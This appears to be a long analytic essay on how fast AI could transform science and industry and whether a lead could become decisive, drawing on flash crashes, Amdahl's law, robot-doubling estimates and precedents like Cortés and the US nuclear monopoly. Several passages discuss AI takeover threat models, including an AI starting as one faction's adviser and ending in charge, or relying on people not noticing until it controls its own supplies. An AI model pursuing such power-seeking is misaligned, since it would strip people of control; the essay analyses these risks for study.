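An AI that thinks quickly still has to wait for whatever it acts on to respond. A stock exchange can respond in well under a millisecond, while a drug trial can take years. The same AI could therefore be thousands of times faster than people at one job and hardly faster at another.

### Trading faster than people can react

Financial markets come closest to letting machines act without physical delay. A trade only changes records in an exchange's computers, so a program can buy or sell almost as soon as it decides to. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) describes a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders 5 milliseconds, and a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds.

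Their study, published in revised form in a journal in 2013, looked for sudden swings in share prices between 2006 and 2011. A swing counted if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 swings, more than ten per trading day. By comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate.

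Price swings lasting more than a second followed the usual statistical pattern for markets. The pattern broke down once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950. They infer that below those durations people no longer take part and only machines set the price. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so many end up using the same strategy and trading at the same moment. Quadrupling the number of traders then quadruples the typical swing, whereas it would only double the swing in a market with varied strategies.

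Later data suggest a different cause. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 of these swings in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 swings were in a single airline's shares on one day. The biggest jumps tended to come with little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened beforehand. This suggests that so few orders were waiting that a single sale could move the price a long way, whether a person or a machine made it. The swings are therefore weak evidence that machines' reactions destabilise markets, but much better evidence that events in a market can be over before any person could step in.

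In the most famous case, on 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the start to a trader whose program was selling 75,000 futures contracts (bets on a share index). The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as other programs traded more among themselves, even though nobody new wanted to buy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but added only about 200 to their own holdings.

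Then an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, in which the chip that Johnson and colleagues describe could have prepared nearly seven million trades. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let buyers enter new orders and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but its comparison with the stock market is fair. Futures stopped falling at the pause, while CME Group says the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling.

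Regulators responded with more rules of this kind, known as circuit breakers. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial rule that halted trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges also cancelled nearly 21,000 trades from the day of the crash.

People can therefore restrain machines that act far too fast for them to follow, if they write the rules in advance and every action passes through a system they control. An exchange meets both conditions, but the internet as a whole does not. A trade is also much easier to undo than the theft of a file or an explosion.

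Trading programs are fast partly because they do so little computation. The fastest published speed for a frontier model is 750 tokens per second, or 1.3 milliseconds per token. The trading chip could prepare 1,800 trades in that time. Even so, a language model running at that speed could write almost 500 tokens in the time a grandmaster takes to notice the checkmate.

### Small bodies for fast minds

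Moving matter takes longer than changing a record, and large objects take longer to move than small ones. A stick fixed at one end swings back and forth in a time that depends on its dimensions:

time per swing ∝ length² ÷ thickness

If a stick shrinks to half its length and thickness, each swing takes half as long. Limbs and robot arms roughly follow the same rule. The strength of their material sets the top speed of their tips, which is about the same at any size, and the tip of a shorter arm has less distance to cover.

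In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson uses this rule to match bodies to emulated human brains, which can run at many different speeds. People react in about a tenth of a second. Their limbs take at least that long to change position, so faster reactions would be wasted. A mind that runs a thousand times faster would suit a body a thousandth as tall, or about 1.7 millimetres. In a full-sized body, reaching for a cup would seem to it to take eight minutes.

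A body a thousandth of our height would be a millionth as strong, because strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle or motor, but it would weigh only a billionth as much. A billion such bodies would weigh as much as one person and could together exert a thousand times the force. If their limbs moved as fast as ours, they would do a thousand times as much work per second. They would also need a thousand times the power, about 100 kilowatts if a person can keep up 100 watts of physical work, and would have to get rid of the heat. Small machines could therefore speed up physical work, but nobody yet knows how to make useful robots of that size in large numbers.

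With present technology, a fast AI's easier option is to control many ordinary machines at once. While one crane swings round, the AI can attend to hundreds of others. This multiplies the work done, but each crane still takes just as long to lift a beam.

### Experiments that can't be hurried

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share s of a project's time can't be hurried and the rest goes k times faster, then

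overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose a project takes ten years, one of them spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does the other nine years' work in just over three days. The project still takes a year and three days, so it goes 9.9 times faster.

| Share of time that can't be hurried | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
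|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

The formula is right, but it treats s as fixed, and a clever researcher would try to reduce it, for example by choosing better experiments. If the team in the example ran 20 rounds of tests in its year of waiting and a better scientist would have needed only five, the wait would shrink to three months and the whole project would go almost 40 times faster.

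Simulation can completely replace an experiment when scientists know the underlying laws and have the computing power to apply them. It works well for calculating the stresses in a bridge, but much less well for predicting the effects of a new drug in a human body. Researchers don't know all the bodily reactions that matter, and they need real experiments to check whether a simulation is accurate.

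Running trials in parallel saves time but requires more equipment. Suppose a chemist wants the best of 1,000 temperatures for a reaction that takes a week, and each test shows whether to go higher or lower. Testing one temperature at a time and halving the range after each test would take ten weeks. A laboratory with 1,000 reactors could test every temperature in one week, but it would run 100 times as many tests. Cheap robots would make that trade attractive. However, researchers could not find out within a month whether a drug causes harm after five years, no matter how many laboratories they used.

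### A century of science in a few years

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments have built-in delays and scientists must repeat some of them one after another.

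That is about a tenfold acceleration. By Amdahl's formula, making thinking 100 times faster would speed up a single project tenfold only if waiting took up no more than 9% of its original time. Drug development is far above that limit, since trials on patients commonly take around half of the ten years or more that a new drug needs.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. COVID-19 vaccines worked very well and reached the public within a year. This is a good answer for treatments whose benefits appear quickly, but not for one meant to slow ageing, whose benefits would take years to appear.

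A field can also speed up even if none of its individual projects gets faster. If AI started ten times as many drug trials each year and each trial still took six years, the extra trials would produce no results for the first six years, and after that there would be ten times as many results every year. Amodei's tenfold estimate is plausible in this sense, though five to ten years leaves time for at most one full round of such trials.

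The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in "just a few years". If that means four years, progress would be 25 times as fast. Even if AI could think instantly, waiting for things to be built and tested could make up no more than 4% of the time that sequential work takes now. That seems possible for software and mathematics, but it is hard to believe of medicine or heavy engineering unless robots also make building and testing much faster.

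Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light after "a year or two". Epoch AI splits such claims into two steps. The first is that automated AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build such technologies within a couple of years, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult any of the technologies would be to build.

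Epoch AI proposes estimating how long a given number of AIs, working at a given speed, would need to develop a particular technology. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Calculation can therefore establish that something is possible long before anyone does it. But to estimate how quickly an AI could have gone from that calculation to a rocket in space, we would need to know how much of the 41 years went into thinking and how much into building, testing and raising money.

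### Robots that build robots

The equipment for experiments and production need not stay scarce. If robots could do every job in mines, factories and construction, they could build more robots and factories, and output would grow exponentially. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, estimates how quickly this could happen. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made more detailed calculations in a series of posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

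| What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The world's industrial robots, most recently | 6 years | None, this is the historical figure |
| Robots at first (Davidson and Hadshar) | About 1 year | Today's machinery, with AI doing all the mental work |
| The whole economy (Binder) | 14 months | Full automation, US production methods, all output reinvested |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output (Binder) | 26 months | Nearly half of the possible growth rate given up |
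| A solar power grid (Binder) | 10 days to a month | New short-lived panels and batteries, abundant robot labour |
| Robots eventually (Davidson and Hadshar) | Days or weeks | Machines that reproduce as fast as small animals |

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve human work before robots replace it. An AI that watched workers through cameras and gave them constant advice might make each twice as productive. Better-run companies could triple output again, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it, for a total gain of about tenfold. They reach the one-year figure for robots in two ways. US manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so they could in principle reproduce their equipment in about two years, and better management might halve that. Alternatively, a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work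 a year would pay for itself in five months, and including the new factories needed raises the estimate to about a year.

Both methods work in dollars, as if any factory could make any machine. The two authors call their note rough, and at one point they give the initial doubling time as "a few years" instead of one year.

Binder's method deals with this problem better. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into machinery. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into reproducing itself. With free labour and factories running day and night, it would double in 10 months. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few weeks, costlier mining and energy bring the doubling time to a year, and delays in construction and delivery make it 14 months. If robots and computing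 cost ten times as much as he assumes, that change alone would lengthen the doubling time only from about 11 months to 18.

The main weakness is the starting point, because machinery makes up only 1% of output today and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives. Electricity would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

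A one-year doubling is less outlandish than it sounds, because it would be a smaller jump than two the human economy has already made. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson notes that the economy once doubled every quarter of a million years, then about every thousand years after farming began, and now doubles every fifteen. But two jumps are weak evidence of a pattern, and each took far longer than a few years.

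### From a year to a few weeks

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots must double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough for the doubling time to halve. If it takes three doublings, the middle of that range, and the first doubling takes one year, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years. There would then be 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take six and a half weeks. If it takes five doublings instead of three, reaching that speed would take almost nine years.

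The same extrapolation breaks down if continued far enough. In its most optimistic version, the robot population is doubling in less than a second by the time the Earth can support no more robots. The limit proposed instead comes from biology, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in about a day. Epoch AI rightly calls this kind of comparison weak evidence. A fruit fly grows in food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy would have to mine its own ore and smelt its own metal.

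Energy sets a firmer limit. If a solar panel takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on such panels can't double in less than about a week. Today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it. Binder designs a system that would take about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Its panels are thin plastic film that rolls out across the ground and lasts only a year, which is long enough if the whole grid doubles every few weeks. When he includes the energy for building the factories and the delays in supplying them, he still gets a doubling time of between ten days and a month.

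The design depends on parts that nobody makes at this scale, and one battery component must last a year but has been tested for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up, but robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, might not. His results therefore show that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling within weeks, but not whether something else would.

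### The tasks that remain

All the fast estimates assume that machines can do nearly every task. A few tasks that are hard to automate could slow down the rest, just as waiting for experiments slows down a fast thinker. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even though the machines they already used kept improving rapidly. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production completely would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

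Binder replies that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold, or between four and five doublings, before labour ran short. This is a good argument for tasks that most people can learn. It is less convincing if the remaining task is repairing the machines that make advanced chips, since retraining workers such as accountants to do that would take years.

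### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. A laboratory can invent a method in a year, but companies then have to build products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

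Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they write that organisations in such settings still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals. They give the example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

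The sepsis tool is good evidence that hospitals should be cautious, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a tool that worked. Much of the delay in adopting past technologies also came from people having to learn new skills. Binder argues that AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled workers, who can read the manual and fit into existing jobs. He also considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

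That comparison doesn't help anyone who wants to know what happens after AGI arrives. If production doubled every year, a five-year delay would leave the economy at today's size instead of 32 times larger. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly objected that the calculations show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

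Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. That is partly true, since Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and Binder compares it to the arrival of skilled workers. But the two views also lead to different predictions. If Binder is right, companies should be able to put a capable AI into an existing job within weeks and without redesigning the work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that even very capable systems will spend years in trials, especially in hospitals and power stations.

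Adoption would probably also be uneven. A hospital needs the consent of regulators, doctors and patients to change how it treats people. A company that owns its mines, factories and robots needs far fewer people to agree, so automated industry could grow quickly in a few places while most of the economy changed slowly.

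## Historical cases of one side gaining decisive power

If automated industry grew quickly in a few places and slowly elsewhere, some countries or companies would pull far ahead of the rest. Writers on AI often use historical cases to judge how much power such a lead brings, most commonly the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Britain's head start in industry. None of these leads gave anyone control of the whole world, so none was a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. But some small groups gained power over millions of people within a few years.

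### Three small armies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three commanders to develop the conquistador precedent that *If Anyone Builds It* mentions only briefly.

| Commander | European soldiers | What they took | Time taken | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at first | The Aztec empire | 2 years (1519–1521) | Resentful subject cities, smallpox |
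| Francisco Pizarro | 168 at first | The Inca empire | 40 years for full control (1532–1572) | Civil war, plague |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Major ports around the Indian Ocean | 7 years (1506–1513) | Local rivalries, but no plague or civil war |

Kokotajlo argues against the assumption that an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. The three commanders controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and spent much of their time fighting other Europeans. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did.

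Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and guesses that they would have lacked the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors could learn from earlier campaigns, since the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century and Pizarro had Cortés's example. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A commander can start with a small force because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge, without any miraculous weapons.

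### Who defeated the Aztecs

Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force for the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) considers it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. One of the eight, by Stefan Rinke, presents the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

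The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its warriors fought the Spaniards for about 20 days before agreeing to a truce, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Carballo (2021) writes in *Native conquistadors* that Tlaxcala then supplied tens of thousands of experienced soldiers, along with food, shelter and local knowledge, and that the conquest would have been impossible without such help. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* says the Tlaxcalans were as responsible as the Spaniards for the destruction of Tenochtitlan.

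The allies misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that a victorious city in the region normally taxed the losers and let them run their own affairs, but Spain intended to rule directly.

In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) gives technology a larger role. She agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers, but argues that technology kept the allies loyal. No town could protect its people from raids by armoured horsemen, and ships kept bringing more soldiers, horses and gunpowder. Many allies left late in the war, after the Aztecs captured about 40 Spaniards in one battle. In Cortés's account, they returned once another ship had arrived with supplies. Townsend concludes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded.

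The two explanations fit together, since Spanish technology made Cortés worth joining and local divisions gave him an army. A united Mexico could probably have destroyed his first expedition. In 1520 the Aztecs killed 400 to 600 Spaniards as they fled the capital. Townsend's account also weakens Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors succeeded with little or no support from home. Cortés was backed by a much larger system, with seven ships arriving in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521.

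Historians disagree about how much smallpox helped Cortés conquer Mexico. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) cites Francis Brooks's claim that the 1520 epidemic was mild. The paper itself calls the epidemic devastating, but lists those of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as more severe. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the worst epidemics came after he had won, so disease probably helped Spain keep Mexico more than it helped Cortés take it.

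Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso succeeded without a plague, but this only partly supports the change, because he took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Both commanders who brought down whole empires were helped by disease and political division.

The Aztecs and Incas adapted quickly to Spanish weapons and horses. Aztec warriors made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. Dyck reports that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But neither people could build up a supply of guns, horses and ocean-going ships while fighting for survival. The Spanish also took much longer to establish control than their famous victories suggest. Pizarro's puppet emperor, Manco Inca,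 rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and some regions remained unconquered throughout the sixteenth century.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Officials regularly compare superintelligence with the first atomic bombs, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. It did not stop the Soviet Union from cutting the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948 and keeping them closed for nearly a year.

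One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The American stockpile held 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to Avey's *Tempting Fate*, a study of why countries without nuclear weapons confront those that have them. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the bombs, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 the teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. When the air force simulated an attack later that year, the typical bomb missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target.

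The Soviet Union could also hit back without nuclear weapons. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field roughly ten in Europe. American planners expected to lose most of the continent within months and did not think atomic bombing alone would win the war.

Other explanations concern what Americans were willing to do. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and said he prayed he would never have to use them again, though he was prepared to. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter suggests that the United States did not strike first because killing millions except in self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. On this view, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the values of the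 side that holds it.

We can't tell from one case how much military weakness and moral reluctance each contributed to American restraint. Both favored restraint, so Truman never had to decide whether to take an easy and certain path to world domination. The shortage of bombs explains American caution in 1946 much better than in 1949, when the stockpile was 19 times as large.

The American atomic monopoly did bring some influence. Soviet forces never seriously obstructed the Berlin airlift, and Stalin eventually lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. Avey shows that Soviet leaders feared an atomic attack if war broke out, but finds little direct evidence that they considered that risk when planning the blockade. Fear of the bomb also led Stalin to put scarce resources into building his own, which shortened the American lead.

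Avey cites a count of 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 between states without nuclear weapons. A nuclear monopoly therefore doesn't reliably prevent war. It may still deter some wars, since nuclear powers tend to be large countries with interests in many places and might have fought even more without the bomb. Avey argues that weak countries can risk fighting a nuclear power because they threaten it too little to make a nuclear strike worthwhile.

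Some of these limits would be weaker for a state with advanced AI. Copying a model is far quicker than building a bomb, and a cyberattack doesn't need a bomber. But factories would still have to build any weapons the AI designed, so a lead in physical weapons would begin with the same kind of shortage. An opponent's ability to retaliate would matter at least as much, since several of today's major powers have nuclear weapons. Restraint is the hardest limit to rely on, because it would depend on who controlled the AI, and an AI seeking power for itself might show none.

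### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's industrial lead was less complete than the nuclear monopoly but lasted for most of a century. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents that lead as a possible precedent for AI, because the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would give the United States about 70% of world output. The 70% figure works if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because the American share is already about 25% and can't itself grow eightfold. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share.

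A factor of eight seems too high for the Industrial Revolution alone. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced just over 1% of world output in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. The eightfold rise took nearly four centuries, and much of it came before steam power. A threefold rise, like Britain's between 1700 and 1870, would bring the American share of world output to only about half. Forethought thinks a country would need more than half to outgrow all the others.

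Britain's share of world power was much larger than its share of output. Steam-powered gunboats helped it defeat China in the First Opium War (1839–1842), and by the early 1920s about a quarter of the world's people lived under British rule. But Britain never gained that kind of control over the other countries that industrialised.

Those countries copied Britain's methods, although Britain tried to stop them by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater memorised the design of cotton-spinning machines, left anyway in 1789, and helped start the American textile industry. Capital Economics' *AI, Economies and Markets* credits two later inventions, electricity and the internal combustion engine, with helping the United States overtake Britain as the largest economy. By Maddison's figures, the two economies were already about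 the same size in 1870, so the new technologies mainly widened America's lead.

Forethought regards copying as the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world with AI. For example, American companies would want to sell AI services to German factories, which would build the resulting robots in Germany. An AI company can keep its model on its own computers, which protects the model better than Britain's ban on the emigration of skilled workers protected its spinning machines. But rivals can train their own models on that model's answers, and they can take apart any robot they buy.

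### From human rivals to machines

A single conquest disproves the claim that a small group can never take over a large society. It is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because people remember Cortés for winning. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Counting those as failures and Cortés and Pizarro as successes gives a success rate between 14% and 25%, but most of the failed parties never met an empire. Better evidence comes from 1578, when Portugal invaded Morocco and both sides had guns. The Moroccan army destroyed the invasion force, and the Portuguese king died in the battle.

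Kokotajlo denies choosing only convenient examples. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that a similar story existed from the same period, searched for one and found Afonso. This is a real test but an easy one, because anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. The three cases are also not independent, since the men came from neighbouring countries within a few decades, used similar ships and weapons, and could learn from one another.

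All of these cases involve people with the same kind of brain, so they show what a lead in technology and organisation can do, not a lead in intelligence. The gap between people and a superintelligence could be much larger, and the losing side might not understand the winner's methods well enough to copy them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for superintelligence, includes human dominance over other species, which is a closer analogy because it involves a large difference in intelligence. But other animals did not design humans and could not study us or switch us off before we became powerful.

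Unlike Cortés, whose reinforcements came from across an ocean that the Aztecs could not cross, an AI would initially depend on chips and power stations in places that people control. It would need those people to cooperate, or at least not to notice, until it could maintain its own supplies. But an AI could copy itself in minutes if it had the hardware, and no epidemic could kill it.

The alliance with Tlaxcala may be the most useful precedent, because it depended more on rivalry than on any particular technology. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reasons to want help against the Aztecs, and they expected to stay in charge of their own city afterwards. A government that gave an AI control of its weapons or factories to defeat a rival would be taking a similar risk.

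## Strategic and economic models of a decisive lead

The Aztecs had two years to adapt to Spanish weapons, and Britain's competitors had decades to copy its machines. If AI improves much faster than earlier technologies did, rivals might have only months to catch up. Researchers have studied whether such a short lead could be decisive, using methods from informal arguments to simulations of competing economies.

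### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasons from how quickly AI improves to how many projects end up with power. His argument needs all of these premises:

- An AI at roughly human level can become superintelligent very quickly. Bostrom calls this rise a take-off, and it is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.
- Competing projects rarely reach the starting point together. The runner-up is usually months or years behind.
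- The runner-up can't close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's work in time.
- A superintelligence can turn its abilities into power, for example through hacking, persuasion and new weapons.
- The leading project uses that power to stop its rivals.

A fast take-off produces a single leader if it is shorter than the gap between the top two projects. If the take-off lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes about 12 weeks before the runner-up starts. Bostrom expects several projects to stay in contention if the take-off lasts decades, and thinks a take-off lasting months or years could produce either a single leader or several contenders.

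Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could race ahead alone. He thinks progress comes from many small innovations spread across many firms that buy from and copy one another, so a project that outgrew the world would have to out-invent everyone else combined. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. It produced the mouse but never pulled away from the rest of the industry, which adopted its ideas. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools helped people do research but could not do it themselves.

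Paul Christiano objects that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, many others will have one that is only slightly worse. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the economy would already be changing rapidly when superintelligence arrived. Gradual progress can still be fast, though. Astral Codex Ten describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years. A project one year behind would still have about a third of that transition to go when the leader finished.

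### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought a company might keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

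*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws a central step of the earlier argument, which confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten ideas a year. The rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone becomes ten times faster, the rivals discover 100 ideas a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas, which is difficult if it gets most of its ideas from public research.

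The correction makes a decisive lead less likely when many parties share the work, as Hanson argued, but it matters less when the work is concentrated. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that the company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control of it through lobbying and persuasion.

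### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same exponential path and one of them started earlier, then

capability ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every year | Ratio if it doubles every month |
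|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.41 | 64 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.17 |

If capability here means effective compute, Redwood Research's rough conversion makes a ratio of 64 worth about 1.8 standard deviations of ability, the distance from an average exam candidate to one at the 96th percentile. The ratio lasts only while growth continues. If both projects reach the same ceiling, the follower catches up six months after the leader gets there, so the leader has six months to make its advantage permanent.

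Leaks shorten the lead. If a rival learns all the leader's methods after three months and can use them at once, its six-month delay becomes three, and the leader's capability advantage falls from a factor of 64 to 8. Even small disclosures can help rivals. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a graph of how it improved with more thinking, made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. But people leak secrets at a human pace, so if capability doubles every month, a method that takes three months to reach a rival comes from a system an eighth as capable as the leader's newest one.

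A rival that steals the leader's trained model immediately removes the whole software lead. The rival still needs chips, and with a tenth of the leader's hardware it could run only a tenth as many copies. After a single theft, it will also fall behind again unless the stolen model helps it improve as fast as the leader does. Training on the answers of the leader's model is slower than theft and works only if the leader lets others use that model.

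The gaps between leading laboratories are currently small. Claude Fable 5.2's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was only five points, or about four months of progress, above OpenAI's previous best, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The best models with public parameters are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. China is much further behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

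*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a doubling time of six months for recent software progress. At that pace, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of only 1.6. But published scores don't cover models that companies have kept private, and the gap between their best internal models could be larger or smaller. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a single winner more likely.

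### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the others until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Forethought argues that AI could make growth rates rise with the size of an economy, because more output would pay for more machine workers. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same shares of output, but if each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, the larger country's share keeps growing.

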